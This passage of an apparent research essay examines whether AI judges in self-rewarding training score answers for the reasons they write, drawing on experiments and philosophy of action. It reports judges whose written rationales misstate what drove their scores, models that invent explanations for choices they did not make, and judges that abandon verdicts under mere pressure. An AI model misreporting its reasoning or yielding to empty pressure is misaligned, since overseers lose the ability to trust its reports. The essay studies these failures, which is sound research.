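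One step in this method comes close to testing whether reasons change verdicts. If every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict, the judge gets one attempt back to revise, along with the checklist and the marks, but isn't told the right answer or that its verdict was wrong. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it goes into the training data. A judge that switches has responded to considerations it had missed. But the checklist may make the winner obvious, and the method discards revisions that still end in the wrong verdict, so the successes alone don't show how reliably new reasons change the judge's verdict.

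Where Lai and colleagues had labels but no reasons, they showed Gemini 3 Pro which answer was better and asked it to explain why. They then used these explanations as the reference for rewarding other judges' reasons. A judge trained this way learns to reproduce justifications that another model wrote after being told the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the benchmark, on which it had the lowest share of misaligned rationales of any model tested. It may deserve that rank, but it had an advantage because it both wrote reference explanations and graded the results.

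In the main method of *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model rate a text up to 16 times without seeing the human rating, and kept the first attempt that matched it. Like the filter for the seed judgments in the original self-rewarding loop, this one can let through bad reasoning. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge on the kept attempts raised its average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone left it at 0.191. The written reasoning helped, but the study didn't test whether it resembled the human raters' thinking.

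In a side experiment, they did show the model the human rating and asked it for an explanation. They used these explanations to rewrite the rating instructions for other judges. Agreement with people rose on all three tasks, but on short stories and news summaries it rose less than with reasoning written before the rating.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) compared explanations written from a known answer with reference reasoning, on questions that require combining several facts. The explanations often didn't match the reference reasoning, even when the model could answer the question unaided. They commonly left out facts or included faulty steps. The task was answering questions, not judging, but a model that can't reliably explain a correct answer may also struggle to explain a correct preference.

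Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how training on solutions written to reach a given answer affects a model. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and an instruction to reach it. The researchers kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. On a standard test, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other copy scored 78.9%. On olympiad problems, the gap was 27 points.

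The harm came mostly from the instruction. When the model could see the answer but was told to derive it first, the drop on the standard test shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with more neutral instructions it shrank to about one point. The habit of writing towards an answer also carried over to the test, where neither copy could see one. The copy trained on solutions written that way stated its final answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of cases, compared with 36.5% for the other copy.

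Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A choice between two answers looks more like a multiple-choice question than an olympiad problem, so a judge trained on reconstructed rationales might not lose accuracy either. Its reasoning could still be bad, and outcome-only training can't detect bad reasoning that doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Two rankings in one model

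A self-judging model has a second ranking of its answers besides the one it writes. Direct preference optimization changes how likely each answer is compared with the frozen copy, and those changes imply a ranking. In the symbols of the training formula, the implicit score of answer $y$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. Suppose training has doubled the probability of basil answer A and multiplied that of answer C by 1.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, A's implicit score is 0.069 and C's is 0.018, so A ranks higher. The model might still write a rationale that praises C and give C the higher score.

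Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B and found that the two rankings disagreed on about half the pairs. On newly generated pairs, disagreement rose from 49.5% to 50.3% to 52.5% over three rounds. On pairs from the previous round's training, it fell from 50.0% to 48.3%. Repeated self-training didn't eliminate the disagreement, but changes this small are weak evidence that training increased it.

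Half is also the rate at which two unrelated rankings would disagree. If the written ranking is right with probability $p$, the implicit one with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they disagree at a rate of

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

which is exactly one half whenever $p$ is one half. On RewardBench pairs where it gave different scores, this model's written judgments were right only about 50% of the time. The conflict may therefore be between an implicit preference and a written judgment that was close to noise, and a more capable judge could show a smaller gap.

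Either ranking can count as the model's, depending on the purpose of the question. The written scores decide which pair the model trains on next, while the implicit scores show which answers training has already made it more likely to write. Zhou and colleagues point out that on pairs from the previous round, the implicit ranking usually stays close to the labels that the earlier version of the model supplied. When the two rankings disagree on those pairs, the disagreement is mostly between the current judge and the earlier one. The implicit ranking involves no written reasons, so when the two rankings conflict, a rationale for the written verdict can't explain the implicit preference.

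Zhou and colleagues trained the two rankings to agree and used only pairs on which the rankings agreed. Over three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at about 10.7%. To save time, they read the judge's preference from the probability of its verdict token and never had it write a rationale. The method also made several other changes, including adding a length penalty, so the result doesn't show that leaving out rationales helped. But the model improved without them, as Garg and colleagues' models did.

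In meta-rewarding, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, a model evaluates its own judgments as well as its answers, which is meant to make it a better judge. Training therefore gives some weight to the quality of a judgment, but a well-written justification could still get a high mark even if the model reached its verdict on other grounds.

### What a reward for dependence would need

To favor judges whose reasons drive their verdicts, training would have to include rationales that the judge didn't write. A trainer could take a rationale for basil answer B, change "leaves out drainage, a serious gap" to "leaves out drainage, a minor gap", keep the answer the same, and reward the judge if its score for the answer rises. Changing an irrelevant remark should not affect the score.

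Rewarding the judge for following every edit to the rationale would train it to accept false claims. If the edited rationale claims that B recommends daily watering when it doesn't, a good judge would check the answer and ignore the claim. The trainer would have to limit the edits to matters that the answer leaves open, such as how serious an omission is, or change the answer and the rationale together.

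Another option is to hide the answer when the judge gives its score, as in Singh's evidence lock, and reward the judge for reaching correct verdicts from the written record alone. Singh's judges agreed with people less often this way, but they hadn't been trained for it. With training, a judge might learn to record more of what the verdict requires. It might also learn a private code in which "thorough" simply means a score of 4. The rationale would then fully determine the score without accurately describing the answer. Preventing this requires a separate check of the reasons against the answer, which human critiques can provide.

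A self-judging model could run the editing test without human labels, since the test needs only the model's own scores before and after each change. But its bad reasons would then have more influence on its scores too. Without an outside check on the reasons, a model that wrongly treated daily watering as necessary for basil would apply that error more consistently and pass it on to the next version.

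## What it takes to judge for a reason

Even if training made a judge's scores depend on its rationales, the judge might still not be scoring for the reasons it writes down. Philosophers have studied a similar gap in people, who can have a good reason to do something but do it because of something else. Their conclusions are about human action and belief and may not apply to a language model, but several of their distinctions suggest experiments on one.

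### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reasons by the questions they answer. A normative reason counts in favor of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. An explanatory reason helps explain why the action happened. Suppose a person gives a score of 2 to answer D about basil, which recommends only daily watering and is labeled "written by a student".

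- **Normative:** Daily watering can rot the roots of a potted basil plant. This justifies a low score even if the rater has never heard of root rot.
- **Motivating:** The rater noticed that D doesn't mention light and marked it down for that.
- **Merely explanatory:** The label lowered the score by a point, although the rater never gave it a thought.

The same consideration can both motivate a judgment and help justify it, as the missing advice about light does for the low score. A motivating reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so his reason doesn't count in favor of anything, and we explain the killing by citing his belief. A rater who gave the low score after overlooking a sentence about light would be making the same kind of mistake.

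Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* cites psychological evidence that subliminal factors influence people's choices. These factors help explain a choice, but people don't act in light of them. The date labels that shifted GPT-4o's verdicts without appearing in its rationales may be similar.

Readers usually take a rationale to state motivating reasons. But if they check it against the answer and find every remark true and relevant, they have confirmed only that it contains normative reasons.

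### Having a reason and acting because of it

Donald Davidson gave the standard argument for this distinction in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He analyzed a person's reason for an action as a pair of attitudes, a favorable attitude toward some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. Someone who exercises to lose weight wants to lose weight and believes exercise will help. The pair makes the action reasonable from that person's point of view.

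But the same person could have both the wish and the belief, and exercise only because a friend goes to the same gym. The wish to lose weight would fit the action just as well, but it wouldn't be why the person exercises. So fit alone can't distinguish the two cases. Davidson concluded that a reason for which someone acts must also be a cause of the action.

Davidson agreed with his opponents that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, but he thought the reason must also cause the action. His opponents thought causes were irrelevant. For example, a driver approaching a turn might know that he ought to signal, but raise his arm to wave to someone. Signaling would fit the pattern without being the reason he raised his arm. Davidson argued for causes partly because he saw no good alternative, since his opponents hadn't explained what "because" means in "he raised his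 arm because he wanted to signal".

For the same reason, researchers can't settle the matter by checking that a judge's reasons support its verdicts.

Davidson's causes, however, are attitudes and beliefs, not the sentences in which people report them. A driver who says "I was signaling" may be telling the truth, even though the remark came too late to move his arm. Similarly, a model might internally represent that answer B leaves out drainage, and this representation might cause both the score and the sentence about drainage. The model would then have stated the real reason for its score, even if deleting the sentence didn't change the score. Experiments that edit rationales can therefore show that the written text doesn't affect the score, but not that the model scored the answer for some other reason.

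### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson later decided that causation wasn't enough either. In a 1973 essay in the same collection, he discussed an example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted to kill his victim and caused his death, but we would hesitate to say he killed him intentionally. Philosophers call this problem deviant causation.

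One might require events to follow roughly the course the agent had in mind, which could exclude the case of the pigs. Davidson's second example is harder to exclude. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief make loosening his grip reasonable and cause it, but he never chose to let go. Davidson despaired of specifying the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

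Something similar could happen inside a judge. Suppose it writes that basil answer A "covers 4 topics, including drainage" and then gives it a 4. The remark supports a high score, but the numeral in it may also make the digit 4 more likely to appear again, much as an irrelevant earlier score influenced the new one in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. If the judge gave a 4 because of the numeral, the remark caused the score, but not by being a reason for it. An experimenter could test this by replacing "4 topics" with a list of the topics, or by switching to a ten-point scale, where a pull toward 4 would lower the score.

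Length and tone are more ordinary possibilities. When an experimenter changes "a serious gap" to "a minor gap", the rationale becomes milder in tone, and its content changes too. Some control edits would help separate these effects. In this example, the starting rationale for answer B is "It leaves out drainage."

| New rationale | What changed | What a higher score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "It leaves out drainage, which matters little here." | Mostly the content | The judge gives the omission less weight |
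| "Basil is a delightful herb to grow! It leaves out drainage." | Mostly the tone | Warm wording raises the score |
| "Looking at the answer as a whole, from beginning to end, it leaves out drainage." | Mostly the length | A longer rationale raises the score |

If all three edits raised the score by the same amount, the rationale would clearly influence the score, but there would be little evidence that its content did. The first edit also adds words, so it is evidence that content matters only if it has a larger effect than an equally long edit that doesn't change the assessment.

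### Taking a consideration to support a score

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, argues that a more direct causal link couldn't solve the problem. He writes about reasoning from one belief to another, which is closer to judging than physical action is. In his example, a habitually depressed man thinks, "I am having so much fun", and this immediately makes him think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second as directly as possible, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

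According to Boghossian, the man hasn't inferred the second thought from the first because he doesn't take the first to support the second. Boghossian's Taking Condition requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. The condition would also explain why ordinary people can't simply infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but they can't see that without a proof. Boghossian doesn't claim to have solved the problem of deviant causation, because the taking must still cause the conclusion in the right way.

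A judge like the depressed man might write "mentions pruning" and then give a 4 only because the two often occurred together in its training data. A judge that met the condition would raise the score because it treated the advice about pruning as a merit. Adding "so it earns the fourth point" wouldn't prove much about whether a judge met the condition, because the model could have learned that phrase from its training data too.

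The condition faces two well-known objections. If taking is a belief that serves as another premise, the thinker seems to need yet another belief linking the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion, and so on forever. The condition also seems too demanding for children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend is hiding somewhere else. He seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of support.

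Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, answers that taking can be tacit and can guide thought without a further inference. A tennis player who intends to use a backhand for any ball to the left doesn't have to reason from that intention before each stroke. Wright (2012) proposes dropping the taking condition. Smithies would also drop it, arguing in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

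Boghossian's later paper excludes machines from inference. He is interested in reasoning for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and he thinks we can at best hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible. If he is right, a model judge doesn't infer its scores in his sense. But this follows from the kind of reasoning he chose to study, and it leaves open whether and how a judge's remark about drainage affects its score.

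On a less demanding view, someone can respond to a reason without thinking of it as a reason. Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* starts with a man with a phobia of fire who hears an alarm and runs for the exit in panic. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and it makes him leave, but he isn't responding to it as a reason. Many philosophers conclude that to do that, he would have to think of the alarm as counting in favor of leaving. David Velleman disagrees. He holds that a person can respond to whatever gives a reason its force while thinking of it under another description, just as someone can think about Superman while knowing him only as Clark Kent.

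Silverstein points out that this view works only if the feature to which the person responds is identical to the reason's justifying force, and many philosophers deny that any plainly describable feature could be. A judge with a written standard can meet this condition more easily, because the standard stipulates which features earn points. If it awards a point for covering drainage, the judge can respond to what earns the point by responding to the coverage of drainage, without any concept of a reason. This doesn't show that the standard is a good one.

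Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, also denies that responding to a reason requires a belief about reasons, but he requires more than acting in line with the reason. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business, so he is not responding to fairness as a reason. Safaei adopts the view that responding to a reason means exercising know-how, a competence in using that reason. People can have this competence without believing they do, just as someone can bake an excellent pie and think it is terrible.

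On this view, a judge that penalizes "water it every day" only because poor answers often contain those words isn't responding to the danger of root rot. An experimenter could test for this by putting the same words in an answer about a plant that does need daily watering, such as a tomato in a small pot during a heat wave, where a competent judge would stop penalizing them.

### Recognizing reasons and reacting to them

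John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of this kind of sensitivity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They wanted to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do, but their account of sensitivity to reasons can be applied to a judge without assuming that the judge is morally responsible for anything.

They examine the process that produced an action for two abilities: receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to decide in accordance with them. They also require that the process be the person's own, which is a separate question. The account has three versions, which differ in strength.

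| Version | What it requires | Difficulty or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Whenever there is sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognize it and act on it | It excuses weak-willed people, who know what they should do and don't do it |
| Weak | The person would recognize and act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation | It includes someone who responds only to one bizarre reason |
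| Moderate | The person recognizes reasons in an understandable pattern and would act on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise | It allows for weakness of will but excludes haphazard recognition |

Fischer and Ravizza defend the moderate version. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate the need for a pattern with a football fan who counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket, but doesn't count $1,001 or $5,000 as one. The fan hasn't grasped why price matters. Likewise, a judge that objects to watering basil once a day should object at least as strongly to watering it three times a day, or to leaving the pot standing in water. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are versions of an answer with increasingly serious errors of the same kind, and $S$ is the average score, we would expect

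$$S(e_1) \ge S(e_2) \ge S(e_3)$$

The requirement for reactivity needs adjusting for a language model that samples its output at random. Such a judge will occasionally give almost any answer a low score, so one low score after an error is weak evidence that it reacted to the error. A tester would have to score the answer many times with and without the error and check whether the error shifts the average.

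Coates and Swenson also argue that responsiveness comes in degrees. Their example is Marcia, who is depressed and breaks a promise to pick up a friend from the airport. She would have left her apartment to escape a fire or to collect a million dollars, so she can react to reasons, but only in very different circumstances. A comparable measure for a judge is the smallest error that lowers the score it gives. A judge that overlooks bad advice about watering but penalizes advice to use bleach is only slightly reactive to reasons.

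A tester could separate recognition from reaction by asking the model to list an answer's factual errors in one call and to score the answer in another. If the model lists an error but doesn't lower its score, the problem is with reactivity. Two judges in Xu's study may have had this problem, because they often picked a side after listing evidence against it.

Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that actually produced an outcome, not at everything that could have affected it. Suppose a developer's program would raise any score below 4 to a 4, but the judge gives basil answer A a 4 on its own. If a tester adds an error to A, the recorded score will still be 4, but only because the program now intervenes. The tester would have to switch the program off to learn how the judge reached its original score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point in its article on compatibilism,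 using a demon who stands ready to make Frank Zappa play the banjo but never has to. The article explains that behavior in other situations matters as evidence of what caused the actual behavior.

Testers can't easily be sure that the process inside a model stays the same between tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the layout of a prompt can change verdicts, so testers should keep the layout constant and change as few words as possible.

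### A test with four edits

These ideas suggest a test. A tester takes basil answer A, which covers light, watering, drainage and pruning, and adds a label saying that a professional gardener wrote it. The tester then makes four edits and has the judge score each version many times, with a new rationale each time.

1. **Introduce a factual error.** Replace the advice on watering with an instruction to keep the soil soaked, in the same style and at the same length.
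2. **Remove the error.** Correct the advice in new words. Restoring the original text would be pointless, because a judge that scores each answer afresh would simply be scoring the same input again.
3. **Change only the author label.** Attribute the original answer to a student.
4. **Change the stated standard.** Restore the gardener label and ask how well the original answer suits someone who wants a single sentence of advice.

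Here are invented average scores for a judge that responds to the relevant reasons and for one that responds mostly to polished writing and the author's status.

| Version | Responsive judge | Unresponsive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| With the error | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Error corrected in new words | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Label changed to a student | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| One-sentence standard | 1.8 | 4.3 |

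No single edit is enough to test a judge. A judge that ignored everything would pass the label edit, and a judge that disliked any text with signs of editing would pass the error edit. The correction would expose the second judge, because it would still give the text a low score. If a tester checks only irrelevant changes, a judge can appear to succeed just by keeping its verdicts. The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* kept 94.5% of their verdicts when only the wording changed, but revised only 31.9% when the correct verdict changed.

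Combining two of the edits gives a more demanding test. If the standard covers only the clarity of the writing, the two-point penalty for the error should disappear. A judge that has only learned to associate soaked soil with low scores would probably still deduct points. This is about as close as a behavioral test can get to the Taking Condition, since the error counts against the answer only under a standard that includes accuracy.

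A judge can't be expected to lower an answer's score if it can't recognize that soaked soil harms basil, so the tester should first ask it about this separately. This is especially important for a self-judging model, which may have written the bad advice because it couldn't recognize the error. The label edit is a fair test only if the judge can assess the content for itself, because a gardener's opinion deserves more weight when the judge is unsure. The tester would also need many answers and errors of varying seriousness, because one error on one topic can't reveal a pattern.

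### When responsiveness and stated reasons come apart

A judge could pass this test even if its written rationales had no effect on its scores. The judge writes a new rationale for each version, so the test measures the total effect of each edit and can't show whether that effect passes through the rationale.

A judge could detect errors as it reads an answer but write only about style. The soaked-soil error might lower its score from 4.3 to 2.3, while the judge writes that the answer is "somewhat unclear". If a tester pasted in the favorable rationale for the original answer, the score for the faulty answer would stay at 2.3. This judge tracks quality in a way it never describes. On Davidson's account, it may even be scoring for a good reason, if detecting the error caused the score in the right way, but that reason isn't the one it states. A model can also track quality to some extent without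 stating any reasons, as shown by the "Yes" probabilities in Garg and colleagues' experiment.

A judge might always write about how confident an answer sounds and score it accordingly. The faulty answer sounds as confident as the original, so both get 4.3. If a tester changes "confident" to "hesitant" in the rationale, the score falls to 2.5. The judge's scores do depend on its written reasons, but those reasons ignore accuracy, so it fails the test at the first edit, which introduced the fault.

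In a self-rewarding loop, the judge that detects errors would produce better training pairs than the judge that rewards confidence. But its rationales would mislead anyone who used them to find out what the model was learning to prefer, while a careful reader could tell from the other judge's rationales that it rewards confidence.

Showing that a judge scores an answer for the reason it states requires combining the methods. The error should lower the score, the new rationale should name the error, and changing that part of the rationale should affect the score. But if someone deletes the complaint about soaked soil, a good judge should still penalize the bad advice, because the advice is still in the answer.

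## Whether the judgment is the model's own

A judge could score answers for exactly the reasons it states and still not be exercising judgment of its own. Someone who marks exams from another person's answer key responds to what the students wrote, but the judgment about what deserves marks belongs mostly to whoever wrote the key. The name "self-rewarding" suggests that a model's rankings are its own judgments. In one sense they are, because the scores come from the model and not from a person or a second model. One argument against claiming anything more starts from the loose connection between a judge's reasons and its scores:

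1. A judgment is an agent's own exercise of judgment only if it comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive process, meaning one that recognizes relevant reasons and would decide differently if they were different.
2. In a self-judging model, that process is the reasoning the model writes.
3. The written reasoning often doesn't drive the verdict.
4. So the ranking is often not the model's own judgment.

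The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

### Judging without writing

The easiest premise to doubt is that the written reasoning is the process that responds to the answers. Garg and colleagues' models ranked answers by the probability of "Yes" without writing anything, yet they usually ranked the better answer higher. So some process other than written reasoning responded to something connected with quality.

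In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) gives a philosophical reason to expect such unwritten processes. As a functionalist, she identifies a thought by its role in producing other thoughts and behavior, whatever the thinker is made of. In her view, people who dismiss language models as text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism a network develops to meet it. She cites evidence that Claude models work through complex problems in an internal workspace before they produce any text. If a judge scored answers in such a workspace, the ranking could be its own judgment even if the written rationale had no effect on the ranking.

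But a judging process that the model doesn't write out might not respond to reasons either. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges did worse than chance on comparisons where the worse answer looked better, although their activations contained some information about quality. Anyone who says that the real judging happens outside the written rationale has to show that it responds to reasons. The edits described in the previous section, such as adding an error and then correcting it, could test this without reading the rationales.

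The premise that written reasoning often doesn't drive the verdict is also less well supported than it looks. For instance, the label experiments don't support it, because the judges chose before they wrote their reasons.

### People who misreport their reasons

We could make the same argument about people. We would treat the reasons they give as their process for choosing, cite the good deal of evidence psychologists have that those reasons often don't drive their choices, and conclude that many of their choices aren't their own.

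In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later did a word association task. Memorizing "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average share of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

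People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted about the same effect that the readers reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using general beliefs about what causes such responses, and that these explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A language model could produce rationales in a similar way, since its training text contains many claims about what makes an answer good.

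The shoppers' choices may still have been their own. The stockings were identical, so they had no reason to prefer any pair, and position may have broken the tie. A shopper who would have rejected a torn pair on the far right was still responding to quality, even if her explanation was wrong.

In a more worrying experiment, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Most who saw the cold interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm one found them attractive. The first group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had distorted their judgment and lowered their ratings of the features. Feuer and colleagues' judges may have done something similar when their style scores matched their overall preferences almost perfectly. Even so, the distortion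 lies in the process that produced the ratings, and a mistaken report is only indirect evidence about that process, for people and models alike.

Later work suggests that people can sometimes report their reasons well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch, each described by nine attributes. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Other participants, who saw all of a person's choices, estimated that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that the reports weren't just the inferences from behavior or general beliefs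 that Nisbett and Wilson would have supposed. But the attributes were in plain view, so the finding may not extend to influences like shelf position.

The same design would work on a judge. Researchers could use many of the judge's scores to estimate the weight it gives each criterion, compare these estimates with the weights it reports, and have a different model predict the weights from the scores alone. If the other model's predictions were just as accurate, the judge's report would not show that it has special access to its own process.

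*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of the stocking experiment on conceptual grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she chose the pair that felt smoothest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Similarly, when the judge praised the padded basil answer as thorough, it might have correctly reported its reason without identifying the padding as what made the answer seem thorough.

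### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and in at most 26% when later reports were included. The reasons they gave for swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones, and some cited features that only the substituted face had.

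The researchers call this choice blindness. It shows that people can readily explain a choice they didn't make. Their original choices may still have had reasons, and some of the explanations fitted the face they had actually chosen.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that moral verdicts usually come from a quick, automatic reaction, and that reasoning comes afterward, mostly to justify them. In his social intuitionist model, reasons can still have some effect, because one person's arguments can change another person's reactions and people occasionally reason their way to a new view.

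Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions with another trick. They had 160 people rate their agreement with 12 statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two before asking for explanations. Of the 160, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Their arguments came after the original verdict, as Haidt would expect. But Hall and colleagues argue that if a strong gut reaction had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, yet people missed 31.4% of reversals even among statements they had rated at an endpoint of the scale. They suggest that after-the-fact argument plays a larger part in moral judgment than Haidt's model allows.

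People can retain some trace of their original choice even when they don't notice that it was swapped. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered participants' answers to an online survey before an Argentine presidential election. Participants missed 55% of the changes, but they were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't ask to correct them. Their voting intentions didn't measurably change. Each alteration moved the answer only slightly past the midpoint, so it was milder than a full reversal.

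Choice blindness also affects people who rank AI answers, the usual alternative to self-judging. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and swapped the choice in 200 trials. The participants detected 9% of the swaps. If unreliable reasons meant that a ranking wasn't the ranker's own, many human rankings wouldn't be the rankers' own either.

### When an invented reason guides the next choice

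An invented reason can still be useful. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that habits, instincts and social norms contain information that conscious reasoning can't reach directly. When people rationalize, they work out beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them. For example, a gardener who waters basil sparingly out of habit might decide that she does it because wet roots rot. Although that reason didn't cause her habit, she might then use it to decide how to water rosemary.

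Choice blindness studies give this view some support. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people's preference for the swapped-in option can increase within seconds. Wu cites research in which altered preferences carried over into later choices. The stable voting intentions in Argentina suggest that this doesn't happen with every kind of preference.

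The original self-rewarding loop discards its rationales, so the next version of the model learns from the answers alone. It might learn from basil answers A and D to mention drainage or to write more.

Some other kinds of training do keep the rationales. Whitehouse and colleagues' method made every word of a successful evaluation more likely, including any misleading remarks, so a rationalization could become a standard that the judge applies later. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a judge on the same verdicts with different rationales, one set crediting advice about drainage and the other crediting long sentences, and then have both copies score short answers that cover drainage and long answers that don't. If the copies disagreed, the rationales would have shaped later verdicts, even if they had no effect on the verdicts they accompanied.

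### Answering for a score

The argument's first premise makes ownership depend on how a judgment came about. The philosophers T. M. Scanlon, Pamela Hieronymi and Richard Moran put more weight on whether others can properly ask a person to defend it. Scanlon points out that beliefs and intentions are supposed to change when our assessment of the reasons changes, so it makes sense to ask for those reasons. Hieronymi holds that believing something means having settled a question for oneself, which makes a person answerable for the reasons that bear on it, even if she never consciously considered them. Moran observes that we normally answer "Do you think it will rain?" by considering the weather, not by examining our own minds.

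This changes the significance of a rationale that comes after the verdict. A teacher who marks an essay on instinct and then explains the mark has committed herself to that explanation, and a student can hold her to it. The explanation may be wrong about what caused the mark and still be a reason she is prepared to defend. A model acting as a judge would have to meet at least three conditions to be committed to its rationales in this way.

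| Requirement | A test using the basil answers | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by a reason | Ask again whether leaving out drainage is a fault | The judge abandons the criticism, though nobody has offered evidence against it |
| Revising the score when someone refutes the reason | Point out a sentence about drainage that the judge overlooked | The score stays the same |
| Keeping to the reason across cases | Have the judge score another answer that leaves out drainage | The same omission costs a point in one answer and nothing in the other, with no relevant difference |

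A self-judging model starts each evaluation with no memory of earlier ones, so it can reuse an earlier reason only if someone shows it what it wrote. Otherwise it will probably make up a new one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used random sampling to determine a model's choice in a game, then added that choice to the conversation. The model's explanations changed to fit whichever choice was sampled. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model recovered the supplied reason.

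Wu tested whether judges would stand by a choice that was still in view. Fifteen judges, all from 2025 or earlier, compared two answers. Wu then calmly told each judge it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When the first reply contained only a letter and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other judges also became significantly more likely to accept the claim, but six corrected it almost every time with or without their reasoning. This suggests that written reasons help some judges stick to a choice afterwards, whether or not the reasons helped produce it.

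The same judges gave way easily to pressure. When Wu correctly stated their choice but pressed them to change it, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. A judge that revises its score after a sound objection meets the second requirement only if it doesn't also revise after an empty one. We could measure the difference as

$$\text{selectivity} = P(\text{revises} \mid \text{sound objection}) - P(\text{revises} \mid \text{mere pressure})$$

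A judge that gave in to mere pressure 91.4% of the time could score at most 0.086, even if it accepted every sound objection.

Holding firm doesn't show that a judgment is the model's own either. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, then gave them another model's supposed answer and let them reconsider. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. The question was the same in both conditions, so the model held on partly because the answer was visibly its own. The models also gave opposing advice more weight than the advice's stated accuracy justified. These were factual questions, but a judge with both habits would keep some scores because it could see they were its own,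 and change others because it gave opposing advice too much weight.

### Commitment and reason-shaped prose

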